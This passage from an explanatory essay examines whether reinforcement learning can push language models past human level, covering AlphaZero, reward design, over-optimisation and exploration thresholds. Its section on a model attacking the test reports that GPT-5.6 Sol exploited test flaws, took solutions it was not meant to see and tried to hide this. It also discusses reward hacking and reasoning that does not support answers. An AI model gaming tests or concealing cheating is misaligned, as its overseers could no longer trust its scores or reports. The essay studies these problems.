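The first term pulls the estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those from the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. The second term is the same kind of loss that developers use for imitation, but AlphaZero imitates its own search, which looks ahead and so usually finds better moves than the network alone. A better network then makes the search better, and the process repeats.

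| Game | Training games | Training time needed to pass an earlier program | Final match of 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero after 3 days of training |

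The times are short because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated games in parallel. AlphaGo Lee is the version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

Imitating people cannot explain these results, because AlphaZero never saw a human game. It found the 12 most popular human chess openings by itself during training. However, its opponents were programs, and chess programs had been better than the best people for years, using search and evaluation rules that experts had written by hand. Learning from rewards was therefore one way to become superhuman at chess, but not the only one. AlphaZero also used search in every match, so the results reflect both the network and the search. Training still clearly mattered a great deal. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero's advantage came from choosing which positions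 to examine.

The gains were also narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. This is consistent with premise 5, which only requires the skill to carry over to new games of shogi.

### From games to a general claim

Some of the same researchers went much further in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), where they proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals. AlphaZero's only reward in Go was the result at the end of the game, but it learned openings, tactics and endgames that earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. The paper also argues that recorded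 behaviour might not be enough, because a large dataset of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

The paper gives no guarantee of how much experience a program needs to learn, and it acknowledges that one can construct environments where learning fails. Premises 3 and 4 are therefore a conjecture about what powerful programs will do in practice.

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat called the proposal so vague that it means almost nothing, and complained that it rests more on repeated assertion than on specific evidence. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), disputed that a single number can serve as the reward. Both objections have less force against the claim about narrow tasks, which is specific enough to test and concerns tasks where one number can measure quality reasonably well.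 Vamplew's objection regains force for a task like medical advice, where accuracy, caution and kindness can conflict.

By 2025, Silver and Sutton were applying the argument to language models. They claim that human data is running out as a source of progress in mathematics, coding and science, and that AI systems will become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience. They use history to explain why imitating people isn't enough. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved past both explanations by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think a machine would have to do the same. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea, according to the article *Era of Experience* (2026).

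Silver and Sutton stress the source of the reward. If experts judge an answer before anyone has tried it, they say, the result is usually an "impenetrable ceiling", because the system cannot learn strategies that the experts undervalue. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring system or the strength of a new material. People can still supply such a reward. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was good, which is more informative than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Grounded rewards are meant to satisfy premise 1, but measuring consequences does not guarantee it. A health assistant trained to lower its user's resting heart rate has a grounded reward, but heart rate is only one part of health.

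Their main example of the new approach is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. It began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. About half the contestants win a medal, so this result was not superhuman, but it shows that the method used in the game programs also works outside games.

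### What the game programs had

Silver and Sutton admit that the earlier programs never made the leap from simulations, with their exact rules and rewards, to open-ended problems. AlphaZero had four advantages that training for language models often lacks:

| | AlphaZero | Typical language model training | Premise most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | An opponent of equal strength that improves at the same rate | A fixed set of problems, many too easy or too hard | 3 |
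| Simulator | Exact rules that give every next position and the final result | A test suite or answer key for some tasks, human or model judgement for others | 1 |
| Search | 800 simulations before each training move | Usually complete attempts with one score each | 4 |
| Choices | A limited set of legal moves | Tens of thousands of tokens or more at every step | 3 |

Self-play automatically matches the difficulty to the program's skill. However weak or strong the program is, every game that isn't a draw has a winner and a loser, which gives the program a success to learn from and a failure to compare it with. For a language model, developers have to keep finding harder problems as it improves, and these must be problems whose answers can be checked.

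The exact rules matter most for surpassing human performance. The rules of chess identify checkmate correctly even if no human could have found the moves that led to it, so AlphaZero's reward was as accurate at superhuman level as at the start of training. A proof checker is also as accurate on superhuman work as on simpler work, which is one reason AlphaProof could use the same approach, but a human grader is less accurate when the work exceeds human ability.

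Search gave AlphaZero a better set of probabilities to learn from at every move. Basic GRPO instead uses a single score for an entire answer, which may be thousands of tokens long. Tree search is harder to use for text because there are many possible next tokens and often no reliable way to judge a half-finished answer.

Whether a program can start from nothing depends on how many choices it has. AlphaZero's network covers 4,672 possible chess moves, and the program sets the probability of illegal ones to zero, which usually leaves a few dozen. Random play under these rules produces finished games, some of which end in a win. Random text almost never solves a problem, because with 50,000 possible tokens, the chance of producing one particular answer of 20 tokens is about 1 in $10^{94}$. Many different texts may be correct, but far too few to make up for these odds.

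Language models get around this because pretraining on human text makes sensible answers likely enough for some attempts to succeed. But pretraining helps most with problems that resemble ones people have already solved, and it may help little in finding new solutions.

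## Whether the reward stays correct above human level

Premise 1 of the argument requires a well-specified reward, one that still ranks answers correctly when they are better than any person's. Developers can check a reward against human judgement as long as people can tell which answers are good. Beyond that point the check becomes difficult or impossible, but the argument still requires the reward to be correct.

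Flaws in a reward also matter more in training than in ordinary testing. A flaw that affects one answer in a thousand hardly matters to an examiner marking a few hundred papers. But a model that makes millions of attempts will encounter it thousands of times, and training makes each attempt that scores well because of the flaw more probable. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task.

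### What each kind of reward can recognise

An answer key can be more accurate than people doing the task if whoever wrote it had an advantage they lack. For example, a model trained to find tumours in medical scans can earn reward for finding one that every radiologist missed, if the key comes from biopsies done later. If radiologists wrote the key, the model loses reward whenever it is right and they are wrong. Extra time has a similar effect to biopsies, since a mathematician can spend a week on the key to a problem that people get ten minutes to solve.

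A test suite does not depend on a known solution, but it checks only the inputs it contains. If the tests for a sorting function use 20 lists, a program that stores the 20 sorted lists and looks them up will pass. A suite that only passes or fails programs also gives a correct program the same score as a correct one that runs ten times faster. Training on such a suite can make a model more reliable than any programmer, but it does not encourage better programs once all attempts pass.

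Simple checks on text have the same weakness, but worse. IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following, uses 25 kinds of constraint that a program can check, such as word counts and forbidden characters. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) point out in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* that nonsense passes if it avoids commas and the letter "c".

Proof checkers come closest to meeting premise 1, since they are as accurate on superhuman proofs as on ordinary ones. The weak point is the statement to be proved, which somebody has to translate into the formal language. If the translation contains contradictory assumptions, anything follows from them, and the model gets full reward for a worthless proof. But people can often check a statement of a few lines even if they could never have found the proof.

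Rewards based on measured quantities, such as a program's running time, have no maximum score. If the fastest known program takes 10 seconds, one that takes 8 scores higher. Such rewards therefore suit attempts to beat the best known solution to a single open problem. Each program also has to be checked for correctness, because otherwise a program that does nothing could get the best score. The measurement has to be precise or repeated. If 1,000 versions of a program are equally fast and the timing error has a standard deviation of 2%, the version with the best time will appear about 6.5% faster than it is.

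All these rewards can identify some answers that no person could have produced. Whether they are accurate enough for training depends on how rare those answers are.

### A small error rate and a rare success

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is truly better than the best person's answer. The checker passes all of these, but it also wrongly passes 1% of the rest. In 100,000 attempts there are 100 real successes and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of the rewarded attempts are real. In general, if a fraction $p$ of attempts are real successes and the checker wrongly passes a fraction $f$ of the others, the real share of the rewarded attempts is

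$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

When the model solves a problem half the time, 99% of the answers the same checker accepts are correct. A developer who tests the checker on ordinary problems will therefore find that it works very well, even though most of the superhuman answers it accepts are wrong.

Under the formula for the reward target, training multiplies the probability of all answers with the same score by the same factor, so the mixture of real and false successes among rewarded answers doesn't change. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, rewarded answers go from 1.1% of the model's output to 99.6%, but only 9% of them are real successes, the same share as before. The training records would show a success rate of nearly 100% when the true rate was 9%. This is still about 90 times the base model's rate, so a model can improve even with a faulty reward. Actual training may not preserve the proportions,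 though. A trick that works on every problem is probably easier to learn than a separate insight for each, in which case the false successes would displace the real ones.

For half of the rewarded attempts to be real, $f$ has to be about as small as $p$. Adding a second checker that also wrongly passes 1% would raise the share of rewarded attempts that are real to 91% if the two checkers' errors were independent, but if both wrongly passed the same attempts, the second would not help.

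Guessing produces false successes even when the answer key is perfect. If a model works out the answer to a multiple-choice question on 1% of attempts and otherwise guesses among four options, only about 4% of its correct answers come from working it out. The problem is much smaller for questions with a numerical answer, because a guess is rarely right.

### Why judging can be easier than producing

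Many tasks have no answer key, tests or measurement, so developers rely on a reward model trained to predict human preferences. This reward reflects only the qualities people can see in an answer. A language model trained on it can still learn to write better answers than people can, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Someone can check a sudoku in a minute that would have taken them an hour to solve, and can tell which of two jokes is funnier without being able to write either.

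Suppose the quality of the best writer's answers follows a bell curve. The best of 16 answers is then on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the writer's mean. If the writer can pick it out, a model trained on the writer's judgement alone to answer at that level every time would be better than the writer on average. The judge doesn't have to be very accurate. If judged quality also follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.6 with true quality, the judge's top choice is on average 0.6 × 1.77, or 1.06, standard deviations above the mean.

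*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave early evidence that human judgements can train a model to produce work that people prefer to the human examples it started from. The team, at OpenAI, used RLHF to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation. The human summaries were a weak reference, because Reddit users had written them for their own posts, and part of the model's advantage came from writing longer summaries.

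The team also found that as they trained models to score higher on the reward model, people at first liked the summaries more. With further training the score kept rising but people liked the summaries less, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. This is over-optimisation, which means maximising an imperfect reward past the point where true performance begins to fall.

For some years this limited how developers could use reinforcement learning on language models. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2024 post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called the reward model "just a vibe check" and wrote that training against it cannot run for long before the model learns to game it. Verifiable rewards have since allowed much longer training in mathematics and programming, but they don't provide an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke, a problem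 Karpathy also raised.

### How over-optimisation grows with distance

Leo Gao and colleagues measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for them. The team trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's choices, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from where it started. With distance $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$, the gold score followed

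$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The first formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The second is for reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ measures how fast the true score rises at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty. Both scores are defined as zero at the start.

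Setting the derivative of the second formula to zero shows that the true score peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d^*$. The score falls back to zero at $d = e\, d^*$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large as at the peak. For best-of-$n$, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence.

For example, with the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the true score peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is about 20, and all of the gain is lost by about 148. A modestly better reward model, with $\beta = 0.35$, raises the peak to 2.24 and roughly doubles the divergence at which it occurs, to about 41, but the true score still falls beyond it. Gao and colleagues found that both coefficients change smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy reward model's number of parameters.

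They also found that the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. In their setup, the penalty could keep a policy from going too far, but stopping the training early would have worked as well.

True quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the ordinary answers that the reward model learned from. Noise in the reward does not explain the decline by itself. In the bell-curve example above, choosing the best of more answers always improves true quality on average, even if the judge is inaccurate.

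Later work has extended the law more than it has overturned it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a language model on human preferences directly, without a separate reward model. These methods also over-optimised. With GPT-4's preferences standing in for the true reward, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Discouraging long answers did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The original law describes what happens as the policy moves, but a developer with a fixed number of human comparisons needs to know how far it should move. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the best distance as a function of that number.

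All these studies compare a learned reward with a judge that they assume is correct. The argument about superhuman performance also depends on whether what the judge prefers matches what is true. For example, a model could give advice that the best doctors in the world always approve of, even though it is wrong.

### Expert checklists

One way to narrow both gaps is to replace a general preference with many specific questions. Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, which sells training data, had experts write between 10 and 40 criteria for each of 1,000 prompts. A language model judged whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward depended mainly on the share the answer met. Training a 4-billion-parameter model this way raised the share of criteria it met on new prompts by 15.5 percentage points, and its scores on two outside benchmarks by 8.4 and 10.1 points.

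The team put a lot of work into the judge because, in their experience, training efficiently finds and exploits its errors. Each criterion's author marks a sample answer by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted the words "his heart" as a violation, so the author had to define alliteration more precisely.

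These results come from a vendor with an interest in them, but the gains on outside benchmarks suggest that the model learned more than how to score well with one judge. Even so, such a reward can only credit qualities that the experts thought of. Once an answer meets all 30 criteria, it can't score higher by being better in a way nobody foresaw. Models were still far from that limit as of June 2026, when the best model on the public version of the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion on only 40.4% of the prompts.

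### A database task with a flawed verifier

Rewards that a program computes can also differ from the task, and a project that trained a model to write database queries measured the difference. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses BIRD, a benchmark whose problems each contain a question in English, a database, and notes about what the terms in the question mean. The task is to write a query in the language SQL that retrieves the answer. People score 92.96% on BIRD, and earlier AI systems scored more than 10 points lower, even with elaborate software around the model.

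The usual reward for this task runs the model's query and a reference query on an example database, and gives 1 point if the results match. The team first had experts check about 2,500 problems from BIRD's training set. For each problem, one expert looked for errors, a second checked the corrections, and others settled disagreements. They found mistakes in 52.1% of the reference queries, 26.2% of the questions and 18.2% of the notes. In one problem, the question was about posts with over 1,000 likes, but the reference query selected those with more than 10. Using a language model to find the errors would not have been enough, because the one they tried found only 24.5% of them, although 90.6% of the errors it reported were real.

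Reward training helped only when the problems had been corrected. The base model, Kimi-K2.6, improved by 7.2 and 5.0 percentage points on two test sets after training on the corrected problems. Training on the original problems made it worse by 7.0 and 5.0 points, even though there were 3.8 times as many of them and the run used the team's improved reward. The model had learned the annotators' mistakes. For example, a query that counts people often needs the keyword DISTINCT to avoid counting anyone twice, but many reference queries left it out. In one experiment, a model trained on uncorrected data used DISTINCT properly in only 5 of the 30 problems that needed it.

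Even with correct references, the reward differed from the task in two ways. First, a wrong query can give the right result on one database by coincidence. In one case, the question called for the average value of a customer's orders, but the model's query averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched because each of that customer's orders contained only one item. The team checked for such errors with VeriEQL, a program that searches for a database on which two queries would give different results. Over 300 training steps, it rejected an average of 32.8% of the queries that had earned the reward, and this share did not fall as the model improved.

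The team gave such queries a reward of 0.8 instead of 1. They didn't reduce it to zero because VeriEQL cannot handle every query. If the baseline is the group's average reward, a wrong query that gets 0.8 can still become more probable. In a group with rewards of 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, training makes it more probable because 0.8 is above the average of 0.45. In a group with 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, training makes it less probable because the average is 0.95. The lower reward therefore discourages coincidental matches mainly on problems that the model already tends to get right.

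The second difference was that the model ignored the notes. One note defined "sodium-free" as a sodium value of 0, but the model used its own definition, anything below 5. A reward based only on the result is the same whether the model used a note or was lucky. Ignored notes caused 8 of the 33 failures that the team examined. The team then required the model to turn each note into an explicit condition and check its query against it, and penalized it for skipping this step. The number fell to 1 of 23. The two changes to the reward added another 2.8 and 3.8 points on the test sets.

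| | Notes and questions as in BIRD, references corrected | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| Most common result among 16 answers | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| People, on BIRD's own test set | 92.96% | 92.96% |

The table shows the trained model at about the human level, but the people and the model answered different questions. The human score comes from BIRD's test set, while the model's scores come from 498 problems in a different part of BIRD, after other experts had corrected them. These experts changed the reference query in 16% of the problems for one version and 26.5% for the other. If the test set has as many errors as these problems had, the human score partly measures agreement with the annotators' mistakes.

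The difference is also less than one question, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's 93.0% score runs from 90.4% to 94.9%. *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*, a post by the same team (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), describes the score as exceeding the human mark. The paper more cautiously calls the model statistically indistinguishable from people. So the study is good evidence that correcting a reward can bring a model up to about the human level, but it doesn't show a model going past it.

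The remaining errors suggest that it would be hard to improve the model much further with this reward. Zhu and colleagues examined 64 cases where the model's usual answer differed from the corrected reference, and judged that in 44 of them the question was ambiguous and the model had chosen a reasonable reading. For instance, "Fresno schools" could mean schools in the city or in the county. At this level, the model would earn more reward mostly by guessing which reading the annotator intended.

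### When a model attacks the test

The wrong queries in the database study earned their reward by accident, but more capable models can also look for ways to get a score without doing the work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, saw this in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited flaws in the test software, obtained solutions it was not meant to see and tried to hide what it had done. Its cheating rate was the highest of any publicly tested model.

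METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depends almost entirely on how one scores the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
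| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. Counting the attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model at this level. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for solutions it stole.

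These figures show that a score can differ by a factor of more than 20 from the ability it is meant to measure. They come from an evaluation, so they do not show that reward training taught the model to cheat. If a developer had used the uncorrected score as a reward, though, training would have made every successful cheat more probable. METR could separate cheating from honest work because it examined the attempts. A developer who trains on millions of attempts has to automate that examination, which then becomes part of the reward and has its own errors.

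### Right answers and weak reasoning

When people cannot judge an answer directly, they can try to follow the reasoning that led to it. This works only if the model's written reasoning supports its answer, and a reward for correct answers doesn't require that. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, separately on 40 tasks and measured two properties of its reasoning before and after training.

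The team first tested whether the model uses its reasoning. They cut the reasoning short at each token in turn and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. If the probability hardly changes, the model had in effect settled on the answer before reasoning. They also tested whether the reasoning is complete enough to follow. They removed the answer from the text and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. If GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times, the reasoning contains the information needed to reach the answer.

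Training improved accuracy, but the first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second fell on 17. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without written reasoning did about as well. The reasoning reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, perhaps because the model could not have solved those tasks without it.

Neither measure tests whether each step is logically valid, and larger models on harder problems may depend more on what they write. Weak reasoning doesn't make a correct answer worse for a user who needs only the answer, but it matters when the argument is part of the work, as in a mathematical proof, or when the written reasoning is the only thing a person could check. Yu and colleagues improved both measures with a small amount of supervised fine-tuning on good reasoning before the reward training. Adding the two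 measures to the reward also improved both, without reducing accuracy.

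## How often the base model must already succeed

A model learns nothing from even a perfectly accurate reward if it never earns that reward. Premise 3 of the argument therefore requires that the model sample enough high-scoring attempts to learn from. This premise gives rise to the idea of a capability threshold, which is the level of success a base model needs at a task before reward training on that task produces rapid improvement.

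### When every attempt in a group fails

GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average, so if all $G$ attempts at a problem get the same score $s$, every difference is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a tiny number to it, such as one millionth, to avoid dividing zero by zero. The group then contributes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{s - s}{0 + 10^{-6}}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = 0$$

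A proof with one wrong sign scores 0, the same as a page of nonsense, so the update gives the proof no more weight. Dropping the group average would not help, because the plain policy gradient is also zero when every score is 0.

A group therefore teaches the model something only if it contains both successes and failures. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

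In a group of eight attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 99% if the model's success rate is 50%, 57% if it is 10%, 7.7% if it is 1% and 0.8% if it is 0.1%. Some implementations discard groups with identical scores and sample more until the batch is full. Each training step then carries more information, but the discarded attempts still take computing time.

Even if every sampled answer to a problem fails, the model can still get better at it during training, because training on other problems changes the same parameters. A group of answers produces no update when all its scores are equal. If the reward gives partial credit and eight faulty programs pass between 10% and 40% of their tests, the scores differ and the model gets a normal update. So a model that has never beaten the best person can learn as long as the reward separates its better answers from its worse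 ones. The difficulty is greatest when only complete success earns a reward, as with a proof.

### Coverage and the best of several attempts

Coverage measures how readily a model produces a best-scoring answer. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the base model gives such an answer to prompt $x$ in one attempt. The model then needs $1/p(x)$ attempts on average to produce the first one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define a coverage coefficient that averages this number over prompts:

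$$C = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{p(x)}\right]$$

A large $C$ means poor coverage. Huang's team studied models that improve without outside reward, so in their work the best answer is the base model's most probable one. The same definition applies when the best answer is the one a verifier scores highest.

Coverage limits how often best-of-$n$ sampling can fail. Let $T$ be the number of attempts up to and including the first success, which averages $C$ over prompts and attempts. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds $n$ with probability at most its average divided by $n$, so

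$$P(\text{no success in } n \text{ attempts}) = P(T > n) \le \frac{C}{n}$$

With $C = 50$, making 1,000 attempts at each prompt will miss the best answer on at most 5% of prompts. The true figure can be far lower. If the model succeeds 2% of the time on every prompt, all 1,000 attempts fail on only about two prompts in a billion. Suppose instead that the model always solves 95% of the prompts and solves the other 5% once in 1,000 attempts. Its coverage coefficient is almost the same, about 51, but 1,000 attempts now miss on 1.8% of prompts. The model's average success rate is 95%, which doesn't show how rarely it solves the hardest prompts.

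Best-of-$n$ sampling becomes training if the developer fine-tunes the model on the best answers it finds. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on how often the resulting model fails to give the best answer reliably. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of prompts grows. The other is, up to a logarithmic factor, $C$ divided by the number of attempts per prompt, so more prompts cannot make up for too few attempts at each. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples and evaluates the base model's answers needs more samples as $C$ grows. Methods that explore deliberately can do better, but only when the family of possible models has a helpful structure.

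### The base-model barrier

A single prompt that the base model can never answer makes $C$ infinite, even if the model does well on all the others. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) avoids this by using the success rate that the base model exceeds on all but a small fraction of prompts. It then calculates how many times a trainer has to query the reward.

In their model, an answer is a sequence of $L$ tokens, each chosen from $V$ options, and every prompt has exactly one correct answer. The reward is 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise. On prompts where the base model gives the correct answer with probability at least $\alpha$, a form of policy gradient can bring the average error down to $\varepsilon$ with about

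$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

reward queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number $\gamma$ measures how clearly the correct next token can be told apart from the others. For a target error of 5%, the bracket is 120 when the base model succeeds once in 100 attempts and 10,020 when it succeeds once in 10,000. Once success is rare, making it ten times rarer therefore requires about ten times as many queries.

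Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe prompts where the base model does no better than random guessing as outside its support. On these prompts the success rate is about $1/V^L$, and the number of queries needed can grow as $V^L$, exponentially in the length of the answer. With 10 options per token and 20 tokens, this is $10^{20}$. They prove that for some problems of this kind, no learner that has only the base model and a reward for the final answer can avoid this barrier, so a better training algorithm would not remove it in general. Better pretraining isn't an easy way around it either, because in the worst case, a model that has seen enough correct examples to beat random guessing on nearly all prompts already has about the accuracy that reward training was supposed to provide.

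Process rewards, which score each step instead of the final answer alone, greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. In this model, the worst case falls from $V^L$ to about $VL$, or 200 in the example. Similarly, guessing a nine-digit code can take a billion tries, but it takes at most 90 if the lock clicks at each correct digit. The base model also needs only a reasonable chance of giving the next correct token after a correct beginning, which is far easier than giving the whole answer.

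A small experiment matched the theory. It used 32 clusters of prompts and answers of 128 tokens, with 32 options per token. On four clusters, the base model's chance of a correct answer was below one in a trillion. After 4,000 training steps with 1,024 prompts each, the success rate on these four clusters was still zero with rewards for the final answer, while process rewards had raised the average across the four.

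These results depend on strong assumptions. The model is linear, so training adjusts only its last layer and the features feeding into it stay fixed. A real language model changes its internal features as it trains, so practice on one kind of problem may help with another in ways the analysis leaves out. Real problems also usually have many acceptable answers, and the lower bounds describe the worst case. The link between the amount of training needed and the inverse success rate is probably more general than the exponential barrier, because a model that succeeds with probability p needs an average of 1/p independent attempts to succeed once.

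The theory also assumes that the process reward is always right, which means that a person or program can tell after each token whether the answer so far is the beginning of the correct one. This is feasible for a school algebra problem. For an unproved theorem, checking that a step is valid is easy, but knowing that it leads towards a proof may require most of the insight needed to find the proof. Process rewards are therefore hardest to obtain for the answers that would count as superhuman.

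### A puzzle world with known success rates

For most language models, nobody knows exactly how often the base model would take a rare but useful action. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world where they could control and calculate this rate. They then did hundreds of training runs to test when a model learns such an action from reward training.

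The model plays short text puzzles in which obstacles, such as a locked chest, block the exit from a room. Next to each obstacle are two tools, such as a key and a hammer. Normally the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a small share of games, the key never works and the hammer does. A failed attempt with the key looks the same in both cases, so the model has to decide how many failed attempts to allow before switching to the hammer.

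If the rule changes in 5% of games, the probability that it has changed after $j$ failures of the key is

$$b_j = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^{\,j}}$$

This gives 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With one try left, the key succeeds with probability $0.8(1-b_j)$ and the hammer with probability $b_j$, so the hammer is better once $b_j$ exceeds about 44%. The best strategy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

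The team used a scripted player to generate 9 million games, then trained small models from scratch on them. Most of the models had 10.7 million parameters. To make the switch from the key to the hammer rare, the team in most games used a player that kept trying the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to matter. The share of decisions after two failures that chose the hammer ranged from 1 in 23 down to 1 in 23,000. The team then trained the models with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a step limit. A standard run had 102,400 attempts.

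When timely switches from the key to the hammer were common in the original games, reward training made the model better at judging when to switch. After one failure of a reliable key, the probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22% to 10%, and after two failures it rose from 56% to 77%. When the switch made up 1 in 232 decisions or fewer in those games, none of 90 runs learned it. Training instead cut the base model's small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards.

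### All or nothing

Between these extremes, most runs either learned the new behaviour completely or didn't learn it at all. The test covered nine pairs of obstacles and tools. Of 210 runs at different levels of rarity, 138 didn't learn to switch for any of the pairs, 53 learned to switch for all nine, and 19 learned to switch for some. Even with the same settings, one run could learn to switch for all nine pairs and another for none.

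The skill also spread to cases where the model had never succeeded during training. In one run, it never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues think the model learned a general rule from its successes on the other obstacles, which was to try the other tool once the usual one fails. They did not look inside the models to confirm this. But the result shows that premise 3 should not require a success on every problem, because success on some can be enough if the others need the same skill.

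### Counting successful groups

Whether a run would take off depended mainly on the number of groups expected to contain at least one successful switch. If the base model makes a winning switch on problem $i$ with probability $q_i$, the run uses groups of $G$ attempts, and each problem appears $r$ times, this number is

$$D = \sum_i r\left[1 - (1-q_i)^G\right]$$

The team fitted a curve to 400 runs, which gives the chance of take-off as

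$$P(\text{take-off}) = 1 - \exp\left(-e^{-5.75 + 3.47 \log_{10} D}\right)$$

Training has a 10% chance of success with about 10 expected successful groups, even odds with about 35, and a 90% chance with about 80. Since the count comes from the base model alone, it predicts the outcome before training starts.

The number of groups mattered more than the number of attempts because a second success in the same group adds little. If the success rate is 2% on every problem, a run of 102,400 attempts will contain about 2,048 successes whatever the group size. In groups of 4, these successes fall into about 1,987 different groups. With groups of 256, there are only 400 groups, and about 398 contain a success. In the experiments, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256 and the same number of attempts.

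Repeating a problem gives the model another group of attempts and so another chance to succeed. All 10 runs with groups of 256 took off when they saw the same 400 problems eight times instead of once. Repetition helped more than the number of extra attempts would predict, because the success rate on a problem rises as the model practises it. Restarting lost this progress. With the same total budget, 9 of 10 uninterrupted runs took off, but splitting the budget into eight fresh starts produced at least one take-off in only 3 of 10 cases.

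With more attempts, some runs also learned an action that had looked impossible to learn. At the level where the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions in the original games, the team gave 20 runs four or eight times the usual number of attempts. Fifteen took off, close to the predicted 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer, the count implies that getting half the runs to take off would require about 40 times the usual number of attempts, which the team did not test.

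The same calculation shows how quickly rare successes disappear from a larger run. For 100,000 groups of 8 attempts with the same success rate on every problem:

| Success rate of one attempt | Expected successful groups |
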